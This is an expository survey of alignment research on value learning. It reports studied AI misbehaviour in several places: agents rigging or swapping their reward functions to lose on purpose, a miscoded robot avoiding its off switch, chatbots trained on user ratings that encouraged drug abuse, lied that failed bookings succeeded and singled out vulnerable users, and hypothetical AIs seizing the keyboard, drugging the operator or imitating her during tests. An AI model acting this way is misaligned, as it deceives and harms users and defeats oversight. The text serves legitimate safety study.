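*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises the manipulation problem. It considers an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it, so the agent can optimise the human feedback it learns from. A reward function *R* scores a complete history *h* of actions and observations. A learning process ρ assigns a probability to each reward function, given a complete history.

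A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\; P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Here μ is a possible environment, ξ is the agent's prior over environments, and η is a rule that links each environment to its reward function. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but they can't affect η, so learning the goal is like learning any other fact.

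A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the agent cannot shift the goal on average. From any point in the history *h*<sub>m</sub>, the expected reward function

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy π. If it differs between policies, the process is riggable. The cleaning robot's process is riggable when the owner's report defines the goal, because asking gives an average of 0.7*A* + 0.3*B*, while persuading her gives *B*.

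Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask says. If the child knows the parents agree but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable, and the child learns the same fact from either parent. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

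In the intermediate case, the parents answer independently, and each answer is equally likely. Asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each career, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes banking the right goal and asking him makes it medicine, so no fact about that world determines which goal is right.

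They trained agents on this problem in a small grid. Money one step north of the start is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the score. For comparison, a "counterfactual" agent treats the right career as whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her. The true scores below use that standard.

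| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | True score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

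In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes four moves on a question whose answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids the question because the answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. Until it asks, it counts half the banker's reward.

Riggable agents can also do worse by every standard they might adopt. Suppose that, in a version with no grid, asking the mother deducts an extra point under both reward functions. The agent that knows the parents disagree still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker, whereas if it asks the father it scores 1 as a doctor. Yet a banker and a doctor would each have scored one point more if the agent had asked the father.

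Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a learning process is unriggable, its best policy never gives up reward with certainty under all the reward functions the process might learn. They also prove that if a process is riggable, its reward functions can be relabelled, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy does give up reward with certainty under all of them.

They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that a partial converse holds. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. Constructing that process may require a larger set of possible environments, but the agent's predictions about what it will observe stay the same.

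An unriggable learning process can still let an agent switch to a goal that is easier to achieve. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. White is equally likely to be the favoured side whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

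Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Unless the agent makes the swap, the coin lands heads in the first and tails in the second. The agent still sees heads half the time whatever it does. The goal can now be fixed in each world, so that white should win in the first and black in the second. This makes the process uninfluenceable, but it assigns the same goal to every history as before, so the agent still makes the swap and loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable process protects what the designers care about only if η and the agent's prior link the goal to the right facts.

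Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. If an agent is told to follow whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself and put it in the envelope. If it must instead follow the reward function that would have been there had nobody switched it on, changing the contents gains it nothing. In the formal version, the agent uses what the process would have learned from the histories that a default policy would produce in each environment.

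The theorems assume finite sets of actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and an agent that knows the relevant probabilities. The envelope also requires the agent to work out what would have happened under a policy it did not follow, which is hard for an embedded agent such as Emmy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance. The designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can use.

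### A game with a fixed hidden goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes a fixed human goal in its definition of the problem. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward in every round. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, at the start of the game, but both players know the prior over it. Each player sees the other's actions.

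The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. Finding that pair reduces to a decision problem for one agent with |*S*| · |Θ| hidden states, where |*S*| is the number of world states and |Θ| the number of possible values of θ. This problem is much easier than a general cooperative game with private information, though it may still be very hard.

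In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Paperclips are worth θ apiece and staples 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. The robot starts with no idea what θ is and assumes that the human acts as she would if she were alone. If she makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot infers that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She therefore does better by giving up 0.02 on her own items to give the robot a clearer signal of her preferences.

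A robot that solves this game has no reason to give anyone the drug, because θ never changes and altering the human would only spoil the evidence about it. This matches the version of the cleaning example in which persuasion is worth 3. But the protection depends on the assumption that people's values are static, and on the robot interpreting the human correctly.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two ways a robot can misinterpret a human in games with shared payoffs. A literal human just does the task well, while a pedagogic human chooses actions to teach the robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is teaching. The paper proves that a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human does better than a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human, so mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is worse than failing to recognise teaching.

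A wrong model of what the human values can do more damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

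The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so the human's advice, which can change only those beliefs, has no effect on it. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the loss of 50 lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The best possible result in any other case is 2, so the human's expected reward is negative whatever she recommends.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot treats the shutdown order as one more piece of evidence about θ. Programmers can hard-code obedience, which brings the expected reward to 0.9, but a faulty robot will then avoid the switch if it can. Carey tries two patches:

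- A large reward for shutting down makes the correctly programmed robot shut down too, so nobody gains anything.
- A reward equal to what the robot expected to earn by carrying on works if avoiding the switch costs the robot slightly, and fails if avoiding it pays slightly.

Earlier work had shown that a value learner benefits the human on average when it departs from her instructions, provided that its beliefs about θ are correct. Carey's faulty robot violates that condition because its hypotheses don't include the true reward function, which is again a failure of realizability. The 10% error rate is invented, so the example is not evidence of how often such faults would occur. But people need an off switch mainly when something else has already gone wrong, so a guarantee that depends on a correct model is much less useful.

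*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a CIRL agent always shuts down when a vigilant human would have asked it to. The agent must be able to work out the hidden variable that the human knows, know everything else the human observes, and control whether it shuts down. The human must also never request an unnecessary shutdown. An agent that meets the first condition has little left to learn from the human about her values.

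### People whose values really do change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that θ is static. In its model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), θ stands for the person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action the AI takes affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. The same event can therefore be good according to one θ and bad according to another.

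In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want the AI always to show them, even if he later stopped believing in them. No policy is best by both standards, so they call the problem normatively ambiguous.

Designers then have to choose whose standard applies at each step. Two simple choices are

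$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at step *t* and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the AI's action. The first scores each step by the person's standards at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect use this objective, because they count clicks as they happen. Under it, the AI's first conspiracy theory costs 100, since Bob dislikes it, and each later one gains 100. Over three steps the AI comes out 100 ahead, and it converts Bob whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps.

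The second objective applies the person's original standards throughout, as CIRL does. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories and locks in beliefs he might otherwise have abandoned. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences could similarly encourage unhealthy thinking that the user would have come to question.

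An AI can still have reason to influence people even when its goal is fixed in advance. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to do so, and by his present standards it should, even though he would be averse to a poet's life once he had it.

Judging the assistant by the person's final standards is no safer. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about health, because this works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

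An AI could instead influence people only when doing so is unambiguously desirable. This rule prevents it from converting Bob, but may leave it with no permitted action, because people's earlier and later standards often conflict. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious of these, doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many settings.

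Changing how far ahead the AI plans helps only partly. Under weak conditions, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period always has an incentive to influence people. Shortening the period can create other incentives, because the AI ignores the later harmful effects of its influence.

The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers in Bob's example could fit a different story, in which the influence seems welcome. The model also leaves open which stage of a changing person should count, which is a question about values. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose standards count.

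### Language models trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot on user feedback makes it manipulate users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave some replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

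In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and rewarded encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the political setting, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In the booking setting, its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to rate the chatbot lower for admitting the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

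These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had almost always behaved well outside the advice setting. Williams and colleagues then made most therapy users resistant to manipulation. When only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot still learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice.

Only part of the experiment involves changing what people want. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot gave a single reply, so it was exploiting wishes and opinions that users already had. In the booking setting, it gave them a false belief. The advice setting comes closest to the drug example, because the chatbot's replies made users more likely to choose the harmful action, and a good experience with that action could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

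The 2% result also depends on how the simulation was built. The researchers had another model write background information implying that vulnerable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Real users may give weaker clues, although a system that remembers past conversations might have more clues to use.

Training could produce the chatbot's manipulation without the chatbot planning it, because the training method made highly rated kinds of reply more likely. When Williams and colleagues gave trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in, they found some signs of deliberate strategy, but more often they found distorted reasoning that justified whatever training had rewarded.

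The attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often looked no worse than the original.

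## Finding a person and their goals in a physical description of the world

The designs described so far assume that the machine knows which part of the world is the person. In CIRL, for example, the human is defined as one of the two players. A real machine receives keystrokes, images and sounds, and must work out which of them come from the person it is meant to serve.

Two cases from Wentworth's *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* make good tests for any solution. In one, a cat or the AI itself may be pressing the keys on the keyboard. In the other, the AI has drugged or replaced the operator without an image recogniser detecting it. Wentworth expects better devices, such as voice recognition, to have problems similar to those of the keyboard.

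One commenter suggested that these problems all reduce to questions of meaning, such as what it means for a person to "say" something. Wentworth replied that the missing piece is a mathematical framework, like the one information theory supplied for intuitions about information. For value specification, the framework would have to turn "this system is an agent with these goals" into a claim someone could check against a physical description of the world.

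Treating an agent's goals as a utility function is an idealisation. *Values*, a set of notes on agent foundations, points out that most things we might call agents have no genuine utility function and represent their values in some other way. The proposals below are therefore mostly tests of whether a system behaves as if it had one.

### Comparing goals with mechanisms

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we can predict a system either from its physical makeup or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For a falling stone, physics works better. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "if it's cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but the description "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

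Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a system that usually picks the best output for some utility function. The observer averages over many possible devices to get *M*<sub>d</sub>, the probability of the observed outputs if the system is a device, and over many possible goals to get *M*<sub>g</sub>, the probability if it is an agent. Bayes' rule then gives

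$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid \text{outputs})}{P(\text{device} \mid \text{outputs})} = \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})} \times \frac{M_g}{M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues set the prior odds to 1.

Suppose an AI receives 20 keystrokes from a keyboard with 26 letters. If the typing is random, each letter has probability 1/26, or 4.7 bits of surprise, so the whole string has 94 bits of surprise and probability 2<sup>−94</sup>. If someone is typing a request for a bridge, the letters are more predictable, and the string has only 40 bits of surprise. The string is therefore 2<sup>54</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, times as likely under the second hypothesis. If the AI started with odds of 1 to 1,000 for a purposeful typist, it ends with odds of about 18 trillion to 1. Four keystrokes would have been enough to make a purposeful typist more likely than random typing, since each contributes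 2.7 bits on average and the prior odds amount to 10 bits.

These odds compare a purposeful typist with random typing, so they don't identify the typist. An AI that has taken over the keys and imitates the operator produces the same letters with the same probability, so the evidence doesn't change the odds between the two. The same is true of a recording of the operator, or a program that predicts the next letter and has no goal. The cat is easier to detect, because if it lies on one key, the rule "repeat the last letter" predicts the result far better than any request for a bridge does.

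Adding more devices to the list creates a subtler problem. If the devices include every program, weighted by length as in AIXI, they include an interpreter that computes what any given agent would do. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of the interpreter. With a 30-bit interpreter, the evidence for agency could never exceed 30 bits, however long the operator typed. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises slow programs, which greatly weakens this limit. But then everything may look like an agent, so they propose penalising the agent hypotheses to compensate.

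They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent hypothesis was that the triangle wanted to reach a particular balloon. The device hypotheses were that each move depended on the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The table gives a score for each path in bits, rounded, and a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
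|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reaches a hard-to-reach balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Probably a device (92%) |

A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, although an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid them. The path with a change of goal is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the number of bits needed to describe it as an agent's path rises to 133, and it is classified as a device's instead. By the same reasoning, an operator whom the AI has drugged would still count as an agent whose goal had changed.

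Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so someone has to choose a channel, such as a keyboard, before the calculation starts. The calculation can show that purposeful text is coming through that channel, but it cannot find the channel or identify the person writing the text.

### Changing what an action does

Someone who only observes how a system behaves can mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world.

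In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it starts choosing left.

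More experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. The mouse also changes direction if the ice makes it slip more often than not. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice. The cheese is therefore the goal, and the mouse's position is only a means to it.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that varies the rule behind one variable while holding the others fixed. They prove that it finds the correct agents, decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which people do not. Another is that the experimenters can impose any fixed relationship between a variable and its causes.

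In the keyboard case, the experimenters could swap the functions of the "yes" and "no" keys and tell the operator. She would press the other key, while the cat would carry on as before. An AI that had seized the keyboard would adapt too, but the experimenters might be able to distinguish it from the operator by its goal. The operator would lose interest in the keys if they no longer affected the bridge, whereas the AI would do so if they no longer affected its reward.

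That test fails if the AI responds strategically, for example by imitating the operator whenever it recognises an experiment. The assumptions rule out agents that choose their decision rules for the effect those rules have on others. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real agents learn to do this.

The algorithm also fails when two agents want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a CIRL game, and it assigned all the human's and robot's decisions to a single agent. This is awkward for value learning, because a robot that had fully adopted its operator's goal would be the hardest to tell apart from her. Kenton and colleagues believe that the causal graph is right and hope to fix the step that divides the decisions among agents.

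The result also depends on which variables the model contains. If it includes the keys but leaves out the operator's choice of what to press, the algorithm labels the keys as the decision. If it includes the text on the screen but leaves out the bridge, the algorithm labels the text as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the choice of variables.

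Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether the model includes the process that made it. A finished thermostat does not adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, so by this definition it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater had cooled the room. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system counts as an agent during training, but the fixed policy that training produces generally does not.

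The same experiments can reveal incentives that are missing from a causal influence diagram. In an earlier analysis, a content recommender counted as safe because it maximised predicted clicks, using a model of each user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers might have built the predictions from past clicks. If so, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. By their definition, the recommender would then be trying to influence its users. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable for analysing incentives only when the rules that determine the non-decision variables do not depend on one another. That condition also applies to the reward-tampering diagrams of Everitt and colleagues.

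All of these examples come from reasoning about simple models, and none from experiments on a working system.

### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

Matt MacDermott, who worked on *Discovering Agents*, later helped replace its yes-or-no answer with a score. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as mechanisms but has no rule for doing so. Two descriptions of essentially the same mouse can therefore give opposite answers.

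Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random choice does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, *D* is one of its decisions, |*D*| is the number of options, and Pa<sub>D</sub> is what the system knows when it decides. For each level of competence at achieving *U*, the alternative π′ is the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so it involves no assumptions about the system beyond the goal and how well the system achieves it.

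Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting π′ also walks towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random choice gets log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A mouse whose actions cannot affect whether it gets the cheese scores 0.

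The maximum for 20 choices among 26 letters is 94 bits. If predictions based on the operator's goal encode her typing in an average of 40 bits, she scores 54 bits, the same gap as in the Bayes calculation.

The score depends on what the designers suppose the typist cares about. Any system that follows a fixed rule can get the maximum score when measured against its own output, since some utility function rewards exactly that output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model against the text it writes would show little. The designers have to pick something beyond the text she types, such as the bridge. If they pick the wrong thing, a highly purposeful typist may get a low score.

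In the keyboard example, a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that if everything the operator does affects the bridge only through the text on the screen, she must score at least as high for the text as for the bridge. They present this as an advantage, because evidence of a long-term goal will show up in the near term. But it also means that we cannot tell from the score alone whether she wants a bridge or only certain words on a screen. The experiments that Kenton and colleagues propose could distinguish these goals by cutting the connection between the text and the bridge.

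MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to nearly 0. They then measured optimal behaviour as they enlarged the target area from one square to four along each of two edges. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence of purpose. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so behaved as if those were its only goal.

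In this small case, the inferred goal was wrong even though the agent behaved perfectly. Its reward covered the whole target area, but a narrower goal explained its path better.

Computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of someone typing is not enough. The computation may also be intractable in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues leave tests on real-world data to future work. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different situations.

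*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition of MEG on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It extends the criticism to methods for finding goals in a system's internal states, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. MacDermott and colleagues already concede part of this criticism, since they describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence is not a lack of goals. A score that depends on the observer may still be useful for comparing systems, but it cannot identify which object in the room is the operator.

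### The boundary as a choice of description

Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, which make the boundary between agent and environment part of the description. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a frame consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a resulting world to each pair. A frame is effectively a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

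The keyboard case gives a small example with the operator as the agent:

| | Cat asleep | Cat on the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Operator types "yes" | "Yes" arrives | Gibberish arrives |
| Operator types "no" | "No" arrives | Gibberish arrives |

Another frame treats the operator and the cat together as the agent. It has three rows, for "yes", "no" and gibberish, and one column. Both frames describe the same possible worlds and are equally valid.

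A morphism is a precise way to relate two frames. It has a function *g* that turns each option of the first agent into an option of the second, and a function *h* that runs backwards, from the second environment to the first. The two must fit together:

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every option *a* of the first agent and *f* of the second environment, where · and ⋆ are the rules for the two frames. In the example, *g* sends "yes" to "yes" and "no" to "no", and *h* sends the single column to "cat asleep". This is a morphism from the operator's frame to the combined one, and it shows that the combined agent can do whatever the operator can do while the cat sleeps. No morphism goes the other way, because the combined agent can guarantee that "yes" arrives and the operator cannot.

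The framework needs a list of possible worlds and of each side's options. It contains no utility function, so it cannot identify anyone's goals, and it has no rule for preferring the frame with the operator alone. Researchers can use it to state where a boundary lies and compare the alternatives, but they cannot run it as a test on a physical system.

Such a language may be useful because boundaries can move. One commenter on *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* argued that if the laws of physics allow no perfect walls, the environment can eventually reach into any sealed region. No boundary around a person or a machine would then last forever, so a theory of agents would have to handle boundaries that move.

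### Asking which programs the universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy's approach looks for programs rather than an output channel. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* begins with a difficulty for agents like AIXI. Physics gives no observer a special place, so a physical theory does not specify what any particular agent will see. A dualistic agent has to add bridge rules, which translate the state of the universe into camera pixels, and motor signals into changes in the universe. These rules make its hypotheses longer and can make them much harder to learn. For example, the number of attempts an agent needs to guess a password grows exponentially with the password's length.

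A hypothesis in their theory covers both the physical state of the universe and the output of every possible program. Those outputs are uncertain because no agent can run every program. The theory also replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, an approach called infra-Bayesianism. The agent doesn't have to say which distribution in the set is right, so it can reason about a world too large for it to describe completely.

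A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about programs the universe makes manifest, which roughly means which programs it runs. Suppose a program calculates a digit of π that the agent does not know. If, under the hypothesis, a screen shows 5 only if the program outputs 5, and 7 only if it outputs 7, then the screen makes the program's output manifest. If the screen would show 5 regardless of the program's output, the display is no evidence that the universe is running the program.

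The calculation works only if the agent is uncertain about the output in this special sense. Under ordinary probability, the transform more or less implies that every program is always running. With this special kind of uncertainty, an agent can locate itself without bridge rules by asking on which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code.

If people are also programs in this sense, an AI could look for the operator in the same way. The keyboard would be just another part of the physical state, and the cat's interference would not turn the cat's program into the operator's.

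### Kosoy's proposal for finding the user

Kosoy built an alignment proposal on this theory, called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). It needs a way to decide whether a program is an agent and what it wants. Kosoy's measure of agency compares the program's policy with policies drawn at random:

$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G^*)\,\right]$$

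*G* is the program, *G*\* is the policy it actually follows, and ξ is a prior over policies. *U*(π) is the expected utility if the program had followed π instead. If a policy drawn at random from ξ has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as *G*\*, *g* is 10 bits.

The AI infers the program's utility function by weighing this measure against the function's complexity. The probability of each candidate *U* is proportional to 2<sup>*g* − *K*(*U*)</sup>, where *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*. Suppose that "get the bridge built" takes 25 bits to describe and gives the operator a *g* of 54, so the exponent is 29. "Put some letters on the screen" takes only 5 bits, but half of all policies achieve it, so *g* is 1 and the exponent is −4. Getting the bridge built is therefore 2<sup>33</sup> times as likely to be the goal.

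The penalty for complexity is meant to exclude utility functions that reward a system for doing exactly what it does, which are also a problem for MEG. But it may fail if ξ treats every sequence of actions as equally likely. Suppose it takes a million bits to specify everything a person does, and 100,000 to describe the person's brain. The goal "act exactly as this brain would" has a total of 900,000, which is a million minus the penalty of 100,000. It would beat any ordinary goal that left more than 100,000 bits of the person's choices unexplained. A prior that favours simple policies would prevent this, because it would give the person's exact policy a probability of roughly 2<sup>−100,000</sup> or more. The goal of acting exactly as the brain would then has a total of about zero.

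PreDCA uses the measure in four steps, which the AI repeats for each of its hypotheses about the universe.

1. Find the AI's precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run.
2. Classify the precursors as human, irrelevant (such as animals) or malign, and discard the whole hypothesis if any are malign.
3. Infer the utility functions of the human precursors.
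4. Combine these utility functions, along with the results from the other hypotheses, and act on the combination.

The malign precursors belong to hypotheses in which the AI is inside a simulation run by someone who wants to influence it. Without the second step, the AI might conclude that it should serve the simulators.

Kosoy suggests that an AI could serve one user instead of every human precursor by choosing the precursor closest to it in terms of cause and effect. The user can see every symbol on the AI's display, so the AI's actions quickly affect what she observes. Her actions also quickly affect the AI, though this direction is less clear because the AI's sensors do not record every nerve signal in her brain.

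In the keyboard case, the operator qualifies as a precursor because she could have refused to switch the machine on. The AI cannot pass as the operator by taking over the keyboard, because nothing it does could have prevented its own creation. The cat might also qualify if it could have ruined the programmers' work, so the AI would need the classifier to exclude the cat.

PreDCA is also the only one of these proposals that directly answers the modified-person case. An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does cannot be a precursor. Kosoy therefore expects the AI to find only the people who existed before it modified anyone, and to serve their original utility functions. This protects the operator against the drug, but it leaves out changes of mind she might later welcome.

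### What remains unsolved in PreDCA

One weakness Kosoy lists is that the proposal's definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes. For example, if a hypothesis implies that the operator creates the AI, then supposing that she does not create it contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether she creates it.

The classifier is a larger gap, because Kosoy says she has no concrete plan for building it. She suggests using the measure of agency, the amount of computation each agent uses and a very rough model of the human brain. Once the AI became confident that it had found the right people, it would defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions required, so a mistake at that stage would be hard to correct. Kosoy adds that imperfect agents may not have a single definite utility function, which affects any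 attempt to infer values from behaviour.

The underlying theory also conflicts with what many people want. It requires every agent to obey a monotonicity principle, which roughly means that the agent never prefers that the universe run fewer programs. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can experience only a red room or a green room. The agent must rank both experiences at least as high as either one alone, and either one at least as high as neither. Death is therefore its worst outcome, and an extra copy of it can never make things worse.

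People can easily imagine fates worse than death. In the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a reader asked how the theory could model humans as agents, and Kosoy replied that she did not know. She later called this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. The objection matters for PreDCA because the AI is supposed to infer human utility functions, and no utility function that obeys the monotonicity principle can represent the preference of an operator who would rather die than suffer without end.

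In the same review, about a year after the original essay, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems but considered PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. She later renamed the proposal physicalist superimitation, and her research group, CORAL, now works on an approach called computational superimitation. She hopes people will eventually build superintelligent AI on this approach or a later version of it, after much more theoretical work. She also wants researchers to check its assumptions against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and to build and study scaled-down models. She would not commit to waiting for an academic consensus if other projects were about to build unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

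## Separating what people value from their beliefs and mistakes

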